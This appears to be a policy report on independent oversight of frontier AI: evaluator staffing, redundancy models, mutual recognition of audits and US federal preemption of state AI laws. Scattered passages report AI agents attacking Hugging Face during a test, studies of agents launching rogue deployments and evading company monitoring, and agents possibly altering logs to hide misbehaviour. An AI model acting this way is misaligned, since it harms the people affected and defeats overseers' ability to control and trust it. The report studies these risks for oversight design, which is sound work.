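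The protection is strongest in large markets, because a developer can more easily skip a small market with demanding rules or launch there months later. A law that applies only when a company offers a model to the public also doesn't cover earlier internal use, which can cause harm too. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. For those risks, the place where the developer trains and runs its models matters more.

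Jurisdiction shopping could also return through the choice of independent verification organization (IVO). If California accepted certificates from IVOs in every other state, a developer could keep selling in California and get its certificate wherever the IVOs were most lenient. California would then have to judge the other states' IVOs as carefully as its own.

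## Dividing scarce experts, and overseers who rely on each other

Checking another overseer's work takes much the same skills as testing a model, and few people have them. If a second team recruits from the same small pool, it may weaken the first.

### How many people can do this work

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a shortage of talent rather than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports her remarks and adds that METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. A 2024 METR advertisement for research scientists offered at most $365,000.

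METR's funding has grown quickly. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, though commitments and contributions are not strictly comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years. At $500,000 per person per year, $71 million would pay for a staff of 50 for nearly three years.

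Apollo Research divides its staff among research on scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend), a commercial product for monitoring AI agents, and policy work, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). It now gives studying how future models will behave priority over evaluating current ones.

The government teams appear larger. In 2025, the UK's AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The EU AI Office had more than 125 employees that year, but they included lawyers, economists and policy officials. Congress allotted up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in the 2024 budget. We can't tell from these older figures how many people in each body can run a frontier evaluation. The EU also appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026, as Stan reported. The panel advises the AI Office and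 can alert it to serious risks, but it is not a standing testing team.

Demand is already high. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz, which is about 104 person-weeks if they work full-time. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each released three major models a year, and every model received an assessment of that size, the work would take about 42 people, each working 45 weeks a year. Giving every model two such teams would take about 83 people.

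Four months is also long compared with the time between model releases. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later. Some evaluators want to start earlier. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. Testing during training would take more of the same experts' time.

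Coverage is also uneven. METR lists eight reviews, evaluations and security tests of individual companies between March and early November 2026, six of Anthropic and two of OpenAI. It also investigated the Hugging Face attack and published a joint study of four companies, including Google and Meta. A second team for Anthropic could therefore use experts who would otherwise form the first team for a company that few outsiders have examined closely.

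### The skills one assessment needs

METR's four-company study asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes work that required several kinds of expertise:

- Test designers and software engineers had to build and run benchmarks and open-ended challenges, including one in which agents tried to hack METR's infrastructure.
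- Statisticians and experienced programmers had to judge how well test scores predicted performance on real work.
- People who understood how companies train models had to judge whether an agent's written reasoning was a useful guide to its behaviour.
- A security specialist had to look for ways around a company's monitoring, as a rogue agent might.
- Managers had to negotiate access and protect each company's secrets.

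METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. A study of biological weapons would need different specialists. An incident inquiry may also have to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

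Even measuring capabilities can occupy a sizeable team. Eleven people contributed to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update on models' ability to help with AI research. They warned that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

Some of the most useful knowledge comes from testing several companies' models. If a new model cheats on difficult tasks, an evaluator who has tested only that developer's models cannot tell whether this is a quirk of one system or a wider trend. Apollo Research gives this as a reason for running evaluation campaigns across models. In a job advertisement, it promised engineers an intuition for how models behave "that almost no one else has".

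Experience with one company's safeguards can also help an evaluator examine another's. In March, METR published the results of a three-week attempt to get past Anthropic's monitoring of its agents. In October, it published a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring, which a METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research. If two unconnected groups had run these tests, each would have had to learn separately where such systems tend to fail.

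Dividing evaluators by company would therefore lose more than working time. A better division would be by method. For example, one team could study records of ordinary use and another could stage tests. Each team could still work with several developers. Confidentiality agreements would limit what information the evaluators could take from one company to the next, but the evaluators could keep their general experience.

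### When two small teams beat one large one

A simple model shows when splitting a team is worthwhile. Suppose a team has E person-weeks and spends F of them on set-up, such as arranging access and learning the developer's systems. A share b of serious flaws lies in the team's blind spot, meaning that it cannot find them however long it works. The number k sets how quickly it finds the others. The chance that it misses a given flaw is then:

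miss rate = b + (1 − b) × exp(−k × (E − F))

The exponential term is the chance that a findable flaw is still undiscovered when time runs out. In this illustration, k is 0.1, set-up takes 5 weeks and the blind spot covers 10% of flaws. One team with 40 weeks has 35 left after set-up. It misses about 3% of the findable flaws, and including the blind spot, its overall miss rate is 12.7%.

If two teams split the 40 weeks, each has 15 weeks left after set-up and misses 30.1% of flaws. If their misses are independent, together they miss 30.1% of 30.1%, or 9.0%. But if their blind spots are identical, both miss the same 10% of flaws plus some of the others, and together they miss 14.5%.

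| Total person-weeks | One team | Two teams, independent blind spots | Two teams, identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30.1% | 41.7% | 43.1% |
| 30 | 17.4% | 18.6% | 22.2% |
| 40 | 12.7% | 9.0% | 14.5% |
| 60 | 10.4% | 3.0% | 10.6% |

Splitting a total of 20 weeks between two teams is a mistake, because half the time goes on set-up. One team and two teams do equally well at about 32 weeks in total, or 16 per team if split. Above that, a second team with a different blind spot helps more than giving a single team extra time, because the single team has already found nearly everything except the 10% it can never find.

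If two teams have identical blind spots, splitting the experts never helps in this model, whatever the budget, because the second team only adds another set-up. Partial overlap is more realistic. With 40 weeks, two teams still do better than one as long as less than about 71% of each team's blind spot lies within the other's.

The parameters are assumptions, and real values would vary with the risk and the developer. Evaluators could estimate these values by planting known flaws in test models and recording how long different teams take to find the flaws. The model also depends on the assumption that either team's objection can stop a release, and it does not include false alarms.

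Another option is to put people with different methods on one team. If a mixed team had a blind spot of 5% instead of 10%, its miss rate with 40 weeks would be 7.9%, lower than two separate teams would achieve. METR and Redwood's joint test at OpenAI took this form, but it is unknown whether this reduced their blind spot. Colleagues who share an office and a draft may come to see the problem in the same way. Members could guard against this by writing down their conclusions before discussing them.

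### When each overseer counts on the other

The model assumes that people work equally hard whether or not another team is checking, which may not be true. Suppose one careful overseer misses 10% of flaws. If adding a second makes both relax until each misses 35%, together they will miss about 12%, even if their mistakes are independent. Two overseers with independent mistakes miss fewer flaws than the careful one only if each misses less than 31.6%, the square root of 10%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the limit is about 17%.

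Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site could make it less secure. A new guard might be an insider who helps thieves. Guards might also do less because they expect others to stay alert, and managers who feel well protected might take greater risks.

Irregular's misconfigured hacking exercises are an AI example of a safeguard causing harm. METR began checking its own evaluations for similar incidents and reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of any. Sagan's point about managers could apply if a developer gave an agent more freedom because several outside teams had tested it, but there is no clear case of this yet.

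Michael Ting, in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), modelled a political leader who can give several agencies the same task. Each agency has less reason to put in effort if another may succeed anyway. Duplication can still help when the agencies do not share the leader's goals, but it helps less, and can do harm, when one agency already shares them. A second AI evaluator may therefore be more valuable when the first is indifferent than when it is committed.

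Matthew Stephenson's *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (2011) starts from the fact that officials bear the burden of research while the public gets much of the benefit, so officials may do too little of it. Adding another researcher can increase or reduce the total amount of research, depending partly on whether one person's findings make the other's less valuable.

Suppose careful work costs an evaluator $100,000 and raises its chance of catching a serious flaw by 40 percentage points. Finding the flaw is worth $300,000 to the evaluator in reputation and professional satisfaction. If it works alone, the expected benefit of careful work is $120,000, which exceeds the cost. But if a second overseer has a 60% chance of finding the flaw anyway, and the evaluator gains nothing when both find it, the expected benefit falls to $48,000 and careful work is no longer worthwhile.

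Rivalry can reverse this result. Careful work becomes worthwhile again if the evaluator would suffer more than about $217,000 in reputational damage when its rival catches a flaw it missed. This only works if people can see who missed what, so separate public verdicts would encourage more effort than a joint report that doesn't record who found each problem.

### What hospitals have learned from double checks

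Hospitals often ask a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of this practice. They found insufficient evidence that double checks led to fewer errors or less harm than single checks.

Part of the problem was that many studies did not establish whether the second check was independent. A nurse who calculates a dose without knowing a colleague's answer can catch a mistake that a nurse who only confirms the answer might accept. Nurses also did not always do the checks, with compliance ranging from 52% to 97% in the studies that measured it.

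Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) then observed more than 5,000 doses given to children in hospital. Nurses nearly always carried out the required double checks, but they rarely did so independently. The researchers found no significant link between the required checks and fewer errors.

These studies give a reason to doubt that requiring a second signature is enough, but they do not establish that independent checks fail. A nurse's routine check is also much shorter than an AI evaluation, and a person who repeats the same check many times a day may stop paying attention.

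The distinction between checking and confirming still applies to AI. Four of the eight METR assessments listed for 2026 were reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports. Reviewing a company's argument can expose weak reasoning, but the reviewer begins with the company's choice of risks and evidence. An evaluator who starts without the report is more likely to notice something the company never considered.

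### The case for duplication in government

Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that duplication, which public officials often treat as waste, can make government more reliable. He borrowed from engineering the idea that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts, provided that one part's failure doesn't disable the others. If the parts fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual chances of failing, so each added part reduces it. Merging agencies to remove overlap might save money in normal times but leave nobody to notice when the remaining agency makes a mistake.

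Jonathan Bendor developed the argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985), a study of public transport in three American urban areas. In Minneapolis–Saint Paul, two public bodies disagreed about whether to build a new transit system or rely on buses. Competition gave politicians another source of analysis and made it harder for one agency to present its preferred plan as the only sensible choice.

Landau and Bendor answer the claim that all overlap is wasteful, but they don't refute Sagan or Ting. Landau's engineering argument depends on parts failing separately, whereas people can change their behaviour when they learn that they have a backup. A rival AI overseer may also need access to secret model weights, which a rival transport planner usually doesn't. The case for duplicating AI oversight is strongest where the existing overseer has weak incentives, a competent rival is available and outsiders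 can compare their work.

Existing overseers are closely connected. AISI helps fund METR, which also provides technical assistance to the EU AI Office under a contract, as METR discloses. In the international network's joint testing, some bodies ran tests that others had designed, and Adan and colleagues give the AI Office as an example. Borrowing expertise lets a new overseer start work sooner. But if METR and the AI Office both judged a model with METR's methods, their agreement would add little confidence that the methods had missed nothing.

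OpenAI's four embedded teams avoid much of this overlap by taking different subjects. That is a reasonable way to use scarce experts, but it leaves few second opinions on each subject.

### Money, training and new recruits

More funding will help only if evaluators can use it to add skilled staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", because evaluators need stable funding for their work. Barnes's view that the shortage is of talent can also be true, since METR has attracted large donations, while a university group with capable researchers may be unable to afford the tests.

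Recruitment increases the total supply of experts when it brings new people into the field. METR has hired people from PhD programmes and given full-time jobs to some of its contractors. Its technical staff also includes Ryan Greenblatt, previously a senior researcher at Redwood. A move between evaluators like his may put a person's skills to better use, but it does not add an expert to the field.

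Companies are also bringing in people from outside the nonprofit evaluators. Anthropic is paying for staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards and models, according to CNBC. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Faculty and Vals AI may have engineers who can learn to test frontier models, but experience with business software alone does not prepare someone to investigate deception or biological risk.

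Recruits need supervision, which at first takes experienced evaluators away from their own work. Training recruits on shared projects would spread knowledge quickly but also teach everyone the same habits, so trainees should spend time with more than one team and learn to build tests from scratch.

Evaluators can save labour by sharing software, without merging. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. Engineers at other organisations then have less to build, but they would still need to check some results with other software in case Hawk has an error.

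### AI assistants and shared blind spots

AI systems can do some of the work that people lack time for, as they did in METR's Hugging Face inquiry. In the split-team model, this help would increase k, because reviewers would find more flaws per person-week.

Suppose it doubles k to 0.2. Two teams with independent blind spots would then start to beat one team at about 23 person-weeks, down from 32. With 40 person-weeks, the two teams would jointly miss 2.1% of flaws if their blind spots were independent and 10.2% if they were identical. Faster work makes differences between the teams matter more, because blind spots then account for most of what they miss.

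Two overseers who share an AI assistant can both miss flaws because of it. They might, for instance, each use the same model to pick out suspicious transcripts and have people read only those. Neither team's staff would then see the suspicious transcripts that the model missed. If this caused the two independent teams to both miss another 5% of flaws, their joint miss rate would rise from 2.1% to 7.0%.

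Choosing different AI models helps, but less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

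*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. Models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities improved. Models used as judges also favoured models similar to themselves. An overseer that uses a developer's own model to grade its successor could therefore give the successor too much credit.

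AI-written tests could have the same weakness. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave language models requests with many possible good answers, and different models often produced very similar responses. Two evaluators who asked different models to invent dangerous scenarios might get much the same list.

None of these experiments measured how often two professional evaluators miss the same flaw in a frontier model. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from an investigation in which people can question an AI assistant's conclusions. The international testing exercises are more like such an investigation. In the test by Singapore and South Korea, for example, a human reviewer questioned a pass given by the AI judge that both institutes used.

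Human checking can therefore reduce the risk, but only if people also check cases the AI didn't select. Overseers should read a random sample of the transcripts their assistants label harmless. They could also insert known examples of bad behaviour to measure how many an assistant misses. If two overseers exchanged those results, they could choose assistants that fail on different examples, even if neither assistant is the most accurate on its own.

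Deliberate concealment is harder to guard against. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their misbehaviour and urged companies to treat the tools that record such evidence as critical to security. If an agent alters a log before anyone examines it, neither a different AI assistant nor a second human team will recover what is missing. Overseers need at least one record that the agent cannot change, and someone outside the team that runs the agent should control that record.

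## Mutual recognition and single audits

Overseers who are short of experts and money can rely on one another's work. Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's tests or verdicts instead of repeating them, so a company can sell a chemical, a medical device or an aircraft in many countries after one round of examination. Governments have run such schemes for decades. The schemes have saved much work, but some have spread one overseer's mistake to all the others.

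### How recognition works

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has run a scheme for chemical safety data since 1981. Its members first agreed on what counts as equivalent. They wrote common test guidelines, which describe how to measure, for example, a pesticide's toxicity to fish. They also adopted rules of good laboratory practice, which cover how to plan, record and archive a study.

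Each government then checks the laboratories on its own territory by inspecting them and auditing some of their finished studies. In other schemes, an accreditation body does this by licensing the testers. A lax government could still approve poor laboratories, so OECD members also inspect one another's monitoring programmes.

If a laboratory in good standing follows the guidelines, the other members must accept its data. But a regulator that doubts a particular study can ask the laboratory's home authority to audit it, and can still ban a chemical that another country allows.

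An AI scheme would need the same steps, and agreeing on methods would probably be the hardest. In the 2024 pilot, three government institutes got noticeably different scores when they first tested one model on the same maths problems.

### Accepting data, reports or verdicts

How independent an authority remains depends on whether it accepts another body's evidence or its verdict. OECD members accept each other's test data but judge the risk themselves. In a single audit, one auditor gathers evidence for several authorities, and each reads the report and makes its own decision. An authority that accepts a verdict gives up its own judgement as well as its own tests.

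Suppose an overseer can miss a serious flaw at two stages. The tests fail to reveal the flaw in 10% of cases, and when they do reveal it, the overseer misreads the evidence 10% of the time. Overall, it misses the flaw 19% of the time.

Suppose also that a full assessment costs $1 million, as in the earlier example of five overseers, with $400,000 for preparation, $400,000 for running tests and $200,000 for judging the results. If the overseers' mistakes at each stage are independent, the outcomes are as follows.

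| Arrangement for five overseers | Total cost | Flaws that all five miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each tests and judges separately | $5 million | 0.02% |
| One runs the tests and all five judge the results | $1.8 million | 10% |
| One tests and judges, and the others accept its verdict | $1 million | 19% |

Sharing the data removes almost two-thirds of the cost and still protects the public from one careless or lenient overseer. But the five overseers can't find a flaw that the tests didn't reveal. If a second team with different methods also ran tests, and all five overseers judged both sets of results, they would jointly miss about 1% of flaws. With shared preparation, this would cost about $3.2 million.

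A single audit falls somewhere between sharing data and accepting a verdict. The authorities can notice what the auditor misread if the report includes the underlying records, but they have little to judge if it contains only conclusions.

### What the schemes have saved

The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemicals programme saves governments and companies about €309 million a year, mostly by avoiding repeated tests. This is the organisation's estimate of its own work, but toxicity studies are expensive, and repeating them in every country would cost more and use more animals.

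Regulators that use the same methods can all miss the same problems. In 2009, Myers and colleagues argued that health agencies had relied too heavily on good laboratory practice when they assessed bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Agencies had given more weight to industry studies that followed the rules than to academic studies that used more sensitive methods and found harm at low doses. Good laboratory practice helps establish that a laboratory did what it reported, but the laboratory may still have used the wrong test.

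The OECD's members share data but not verdicts, so they can still disagree about a chemical. In 2023, the EU's food safety agency cut its safe daily intake of bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000. Germany's risk assessment institute disputed the method and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than the agency's new one.

The Medical Device Single Audit Program covers the systems that manufacturers use to control quality. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US jointly recognise private auditing organisations. One of these organisations checks a manufacturer against all five countries' requirements through annual visits over a three-year cycle. Each regulator decides how to use the resulting report. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of a routine inspection, but still sends its own inspectors when it has a specific concern.

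A manufacturer that sells in all five countries can replace up to five routine inspections with one audit. A company that sells only in Canada gains much less. Since 2019, Canada has required the programme's certificate for all but the lowest-risk devices. Some small manufacturers complained that the international audit took longer and cost more than the Canadian one it replaced. Manufacturers also choose and pay their auditors, which makes forum shopping possible.

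The US has applied the idea to research ethics. A study involving human subjects needs approval from an ethics board, and a trial at 50 hospitals could once need 50 approvals. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health began requiring a single board for most multi-site studies it funds, and a wider federal rule followed in 2020.

The evidence on time and cost is mixed. A 2010 study by Wagner and colleagues found that hospitals using an earlier central board run by the National Cancer Institute completed reviews about 34 days faster, and their research staff spent about six fewer hours on each one. But the board cost roughly $161,000 a month to run, and even after savings, its net cost was about $55,000 a month. The researchers expected it to save money if hospitals used it as intended.

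Hospitals had joined that board voluntarily, so the figures may not apply to the later requirement. With a single board, each hospital must still sign an agreement to rely on it and check matters such as local law, staff training and conflicts of interest. A single audit could likewise spare an AI developer repeated tests but add negotiations between the authorities that rely on the audit.

### Security certificates that other states accept

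Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. About 30 countries have agreed to accept one another's certificates, though only some of them issue any. The standard followed an American system in which the National Security Agency evaluated products itself.

Under Common Criteria, the vendor chooses a commercial laboratory and pays for the evaluation. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, warn that this encourages vendors to look for a lenient laboratory. As safeguards, a government body reads the laboratory's report before granting a certificate, and can revoke the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business.

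The researchers also examined the terminals on which shoppers enter their card PINs. One of them, the Ingenico i3300, was supposed to detect or resist any device added to record PINs, but its rear compartment was large enough to hide one. A criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried unencrypted PINs and card details. Criminals were making similar attacks before the researchers published their findings.

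Vendors advertised the terminal as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers could not find out which laboratory had done the evaluation, and nobody would give them the report. It turned out that a licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had checked the result. A British banking association ran its own scheme and called such products "evaluated" instead of "certified".

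The i3300 is therefore evidence of how a trusted name can be used without the checks that earned it that trust, not evidence that a government certifier missed an obvious flaw. According to Murdoch and colleagues, the British agency responsible for Common Criteria appeared uninterested in stopping such use.

Another case in the same paper involves the IBM 4758, a device that protects banks' encryption keys. It achieved the highest level under a separate American standard after stringent tests of its hardware, but those tests left out the banking software loaded on it. An attacker could exploit that software to extract the keys without breaching the physical defences. An AI certificate could mislead in the same way if an evaluator tested a model alone and the developer then sold it with tools that let it act on the internet.

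Common Criteria was already drawing complaints in the 2000s. FCW's *GAO* (2006) reported that the US Government Accountability Office had found no metrics or other evidence from the American programme that certification improved security. The process was also so slow that agencies often found only older versions of a product on the approved list. GCN (2007) reported that vendors called it too expensive and security experts called it a paperwork drill. Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the security company Symantec, said, "We're just going through the motions." Mutual recognition spared vendors from repeating the process in each country but did not make it more useful.

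Since a new agreement in 2014, the members have recognised general evaluations only up to the second of the standard's seven assurance levels, down from the fourth. They can accept more demanding evaluations if these follow a detailed specification that several countries wrote together for that type of product. A group of European states kept a separate agreement covering higher levels.

The members thus cut back recognition where laboratories had to use the most judgement, and kept it where they could agree on specific tests. AI authorities could likewise start by recognising each other's results on agreed tests. The number of hacking tasks a model completed from a fixed set would be a better candidate for recognition than a verdict that the model is safe.

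### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) soon accepted it. Under a US-EU agreement, EASA examined some features itself but left much of the technical work to the FAA, which had delegated many checks to Boeing's employees.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities later concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Authorities that had relied on the FAA's work instead of examining MCAS themselves missed the flaw too.

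The right to refuse recognition did work after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and EASA did so on 12 March, before the FAA acted on 13 March. But this right is much more useful before an accident, and regulators who haven't studied a design have little reason to object to it.

EASA then insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself. It reviewed the flight controls well beyond MCAS, carried out its own test flights and assessed what training pilots would need. It disagreed with the FAA on some points. For example, it let pilots disconnect a stall warning that was sounding falsely, and it temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision landing approaches. Boeing agreed to work on another source of angle-of-attack data.

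The FAA let the MAX fly again on 18 November 2020, and EASA did so on 27 January 2021. The most visible burdens of the European review were therefore ten more weeks on the ground in Europe and the work required of EASA's specialists and Boeing's engineers. The delay was short compared with the 20 months for which the FAA had already grounded the aircraft. EASA has since examined Boeing's designs more closely, including the 777X, so part of the extra work has become permanent.

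An authority that accepts another's verdict avoids the cost of its own examination but loses the chance to catch what the other missed. If companies can also choose where to apply, the most lenient authority can set the standard for all of them, as can happen when a developer needs a pass from only one of several evaluators. Undercover reporters for the BMJ found a certifier that could have opened the whole EU market to their dangerous hip implant, because one European certificate was valid in every member state.

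Agreed methods, mutual inspections and independent checks of a few important functions can limit the damage. EASA would have had to examine MCAS to find the problem with it, but would not have needed to repeat the entire American certification.

### Recognition between AI safety institutes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was an early supporter of mutual recognition for AI tests. Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (25 March 2024) proposed that countries coordinate by "developing shared standards and experimenting with Mutual Recognition agreements". This was one item in a list of what a testing regime should achieve, and the company did not explain whether countries should accept each other's data or verdicts.

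Anthropic also described a dilemma in which tests that are easy to run but inaccurate do little for safety, while accurate tests that are hard to run favour companies with more money. Mutual recognition could ease this, because a smaller developer would have to pay for a demanding test only once if several countries accepted it. Anthropic would benefit too, since it sells its models in many countries. Anthropic (2026) called in June for governments to require outside evaluation of the most capable models.

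The most detailed proposal for two particular bodies concerns the EU AI Office and the UK's AISI. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, sorted their possible joint work by how closely the two should cooperate:

- They could recognise each other's evaluation results and jointly test models after release.
- They could agree on who evaluates which systems, and develop consistent ways to accredit the people who design evaluations.
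- They could share evaluation tools and their interpretations of results.
- They should work separately where a test needs sensitive information or special access to a model, and could both interpret the same results when the method is uncertain.

The last suggestion is close to the OECD's approach. When nobody is sure what a test score means, a second interpretation of the same data takes little work and may be valuable. The proposal to divide systems between the two bodies would save more work, but each system would have only one evaluator, as with OpenAI's embedded teams.

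Thurnherr and colleagues argue that fragmented rules increase the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between jurisdictions. Common standards would reduce that risk, but mutual recognition without them would increase it, because a company could take its model to the more lenient institute and use the result in both jurisdictions.

When the proposal appeared, AISI had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. Recognition would therefore have meant the EU relying on British results. The AI Office has since taken part in joint testing, but it remains a regulator that can investigate breaches of the law, whereas AISI depends on developers' cooperation. If the EU used an AISI verdict to enforce its law, developers might become more reluctant to give AISI access.

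Extending recognition to more countries would be harder still. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the international network began with ten members and that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes. Separate agreements between every pair of those 14 would require 91 agreements in total. A single common agreement would avoid that, but every member would then have to trust the weakest institute.

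Secrecy also makes mutual recognition harder. CEPA notes that government institutes can draw on national security information, which makes them useful for testing dangerous capabilities. But an institute may be unable to show its foreign partners the questions or the model's answers, and could then offer them only its verdict. Under mutual recognition, independent checking would therefore be weakest for the risks where a missed danger could do the most harm.

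None of these proposals appears to have produced a binding agreement between safety institutes to accept one another's verdicts on frontier models. The institutes do share methods and run joint tests, which is useful preparation for such an agreement. For high-risk AI systems, a separate category, the EU AI Act lets a testing body outside the EU do the work of a notified body if its country has a suitable agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements.

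### Equivalence clauses in state laws

A state can achieve something similar without an agreement through an equivalence clause, which lets a company meet one law's requirement by complying with another. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers that took effect in January 2026, has one for reporting serious safety incidents. The state's emergency services office may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal requirements instead.

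California keeps control under this clause because it decides which federal standards are equivalent and can withdraw a designation. However, the clause covers incident reports, not audits, and it takes effect only if the state designates a suitable federal standard.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination and other harms from automated decisions, had a broader clause that let companies reuse an impact assessment prepared under another law if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect to the one the Act required. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Act on 14 May 2026, before its main duties took effect. The new law relies on notices to consumers, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected that it removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase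 State AI* (2026).

An audit clause modelled on California's could let Illinois accept a federal audit once its own audit requirement begins in 2028. The state would have to compare what the auditors examine and how they are chosen, and insist on seeing their evidence, because two laws that both require an annual independent audit can still provide very different protection.

### The federal override

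Congress could go further and forbid states from demanding their own audits. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate people who use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

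The sponsors meant the clause to cover laws that states have already passed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. A court might still read the word "new" as exempting existing laws. If the clause worked as intended, Illinois's audit requirement could disappear before the first audit took place.

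In exchange, the bill would create federal audits. A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual independent audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The first compliance audits would be due within a year of enactment, so if the bill were enacted in 2027, they could come at about the same time as Illinois's.

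The override would cover more developers than these duties would. The federal audits would apply only to large frontier developers, but Section 9 defines an AI developer as almost any organisation that builds, trains or owns a model. A frontier developer that had spent $800 million would not need a federal audit, and no state could require one for catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the bill gives it no power to lower them.

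For the largest developers, the arrangement would resemble a single audit. One IVO would do the assessment, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million a day per violation. The states would still depend heavily on federal officials. A state that thought a developer had redacted too much of a published report could only ask the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security to review the redactions.

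The bill has some safeguards that Common Criteria lacked in practice. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Regulations would require the department to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. But repeat assessments would be optional, and IVOs would have broad immunity from lawsuits if a model later caused a catastrophe. The quality of IVOs would depend on how often the department checked them.

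The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. That is a reasonable aim, and a federal office might attract specialists that several states could not each recruit on their own. But if the federal audit missed a flaw, no state audit could catch it.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported this in June, along with a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would have required IVO audits twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed,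 but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed its sweeping override.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, thought even three years was too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told the panel that Keith covered in December. The override in the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no end date. Fiefia accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he wanted states to keep authority over issues like fraud and children's safety.

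On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed replacing the override with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that are more protective. Broadband Breakfast reported that by 29 November she had published a summary but not the full text. Lau and colleagues relayed a Politico report that the new version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

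Neither version is law, and no federal statute yet cancels the state audit requirements. According to LegiScan, the original bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. It will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws by other means. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has sought comment on a policy statement that could treat some of them as overridden. EPIC disputes that either the president or the commission has the power to override state laws.

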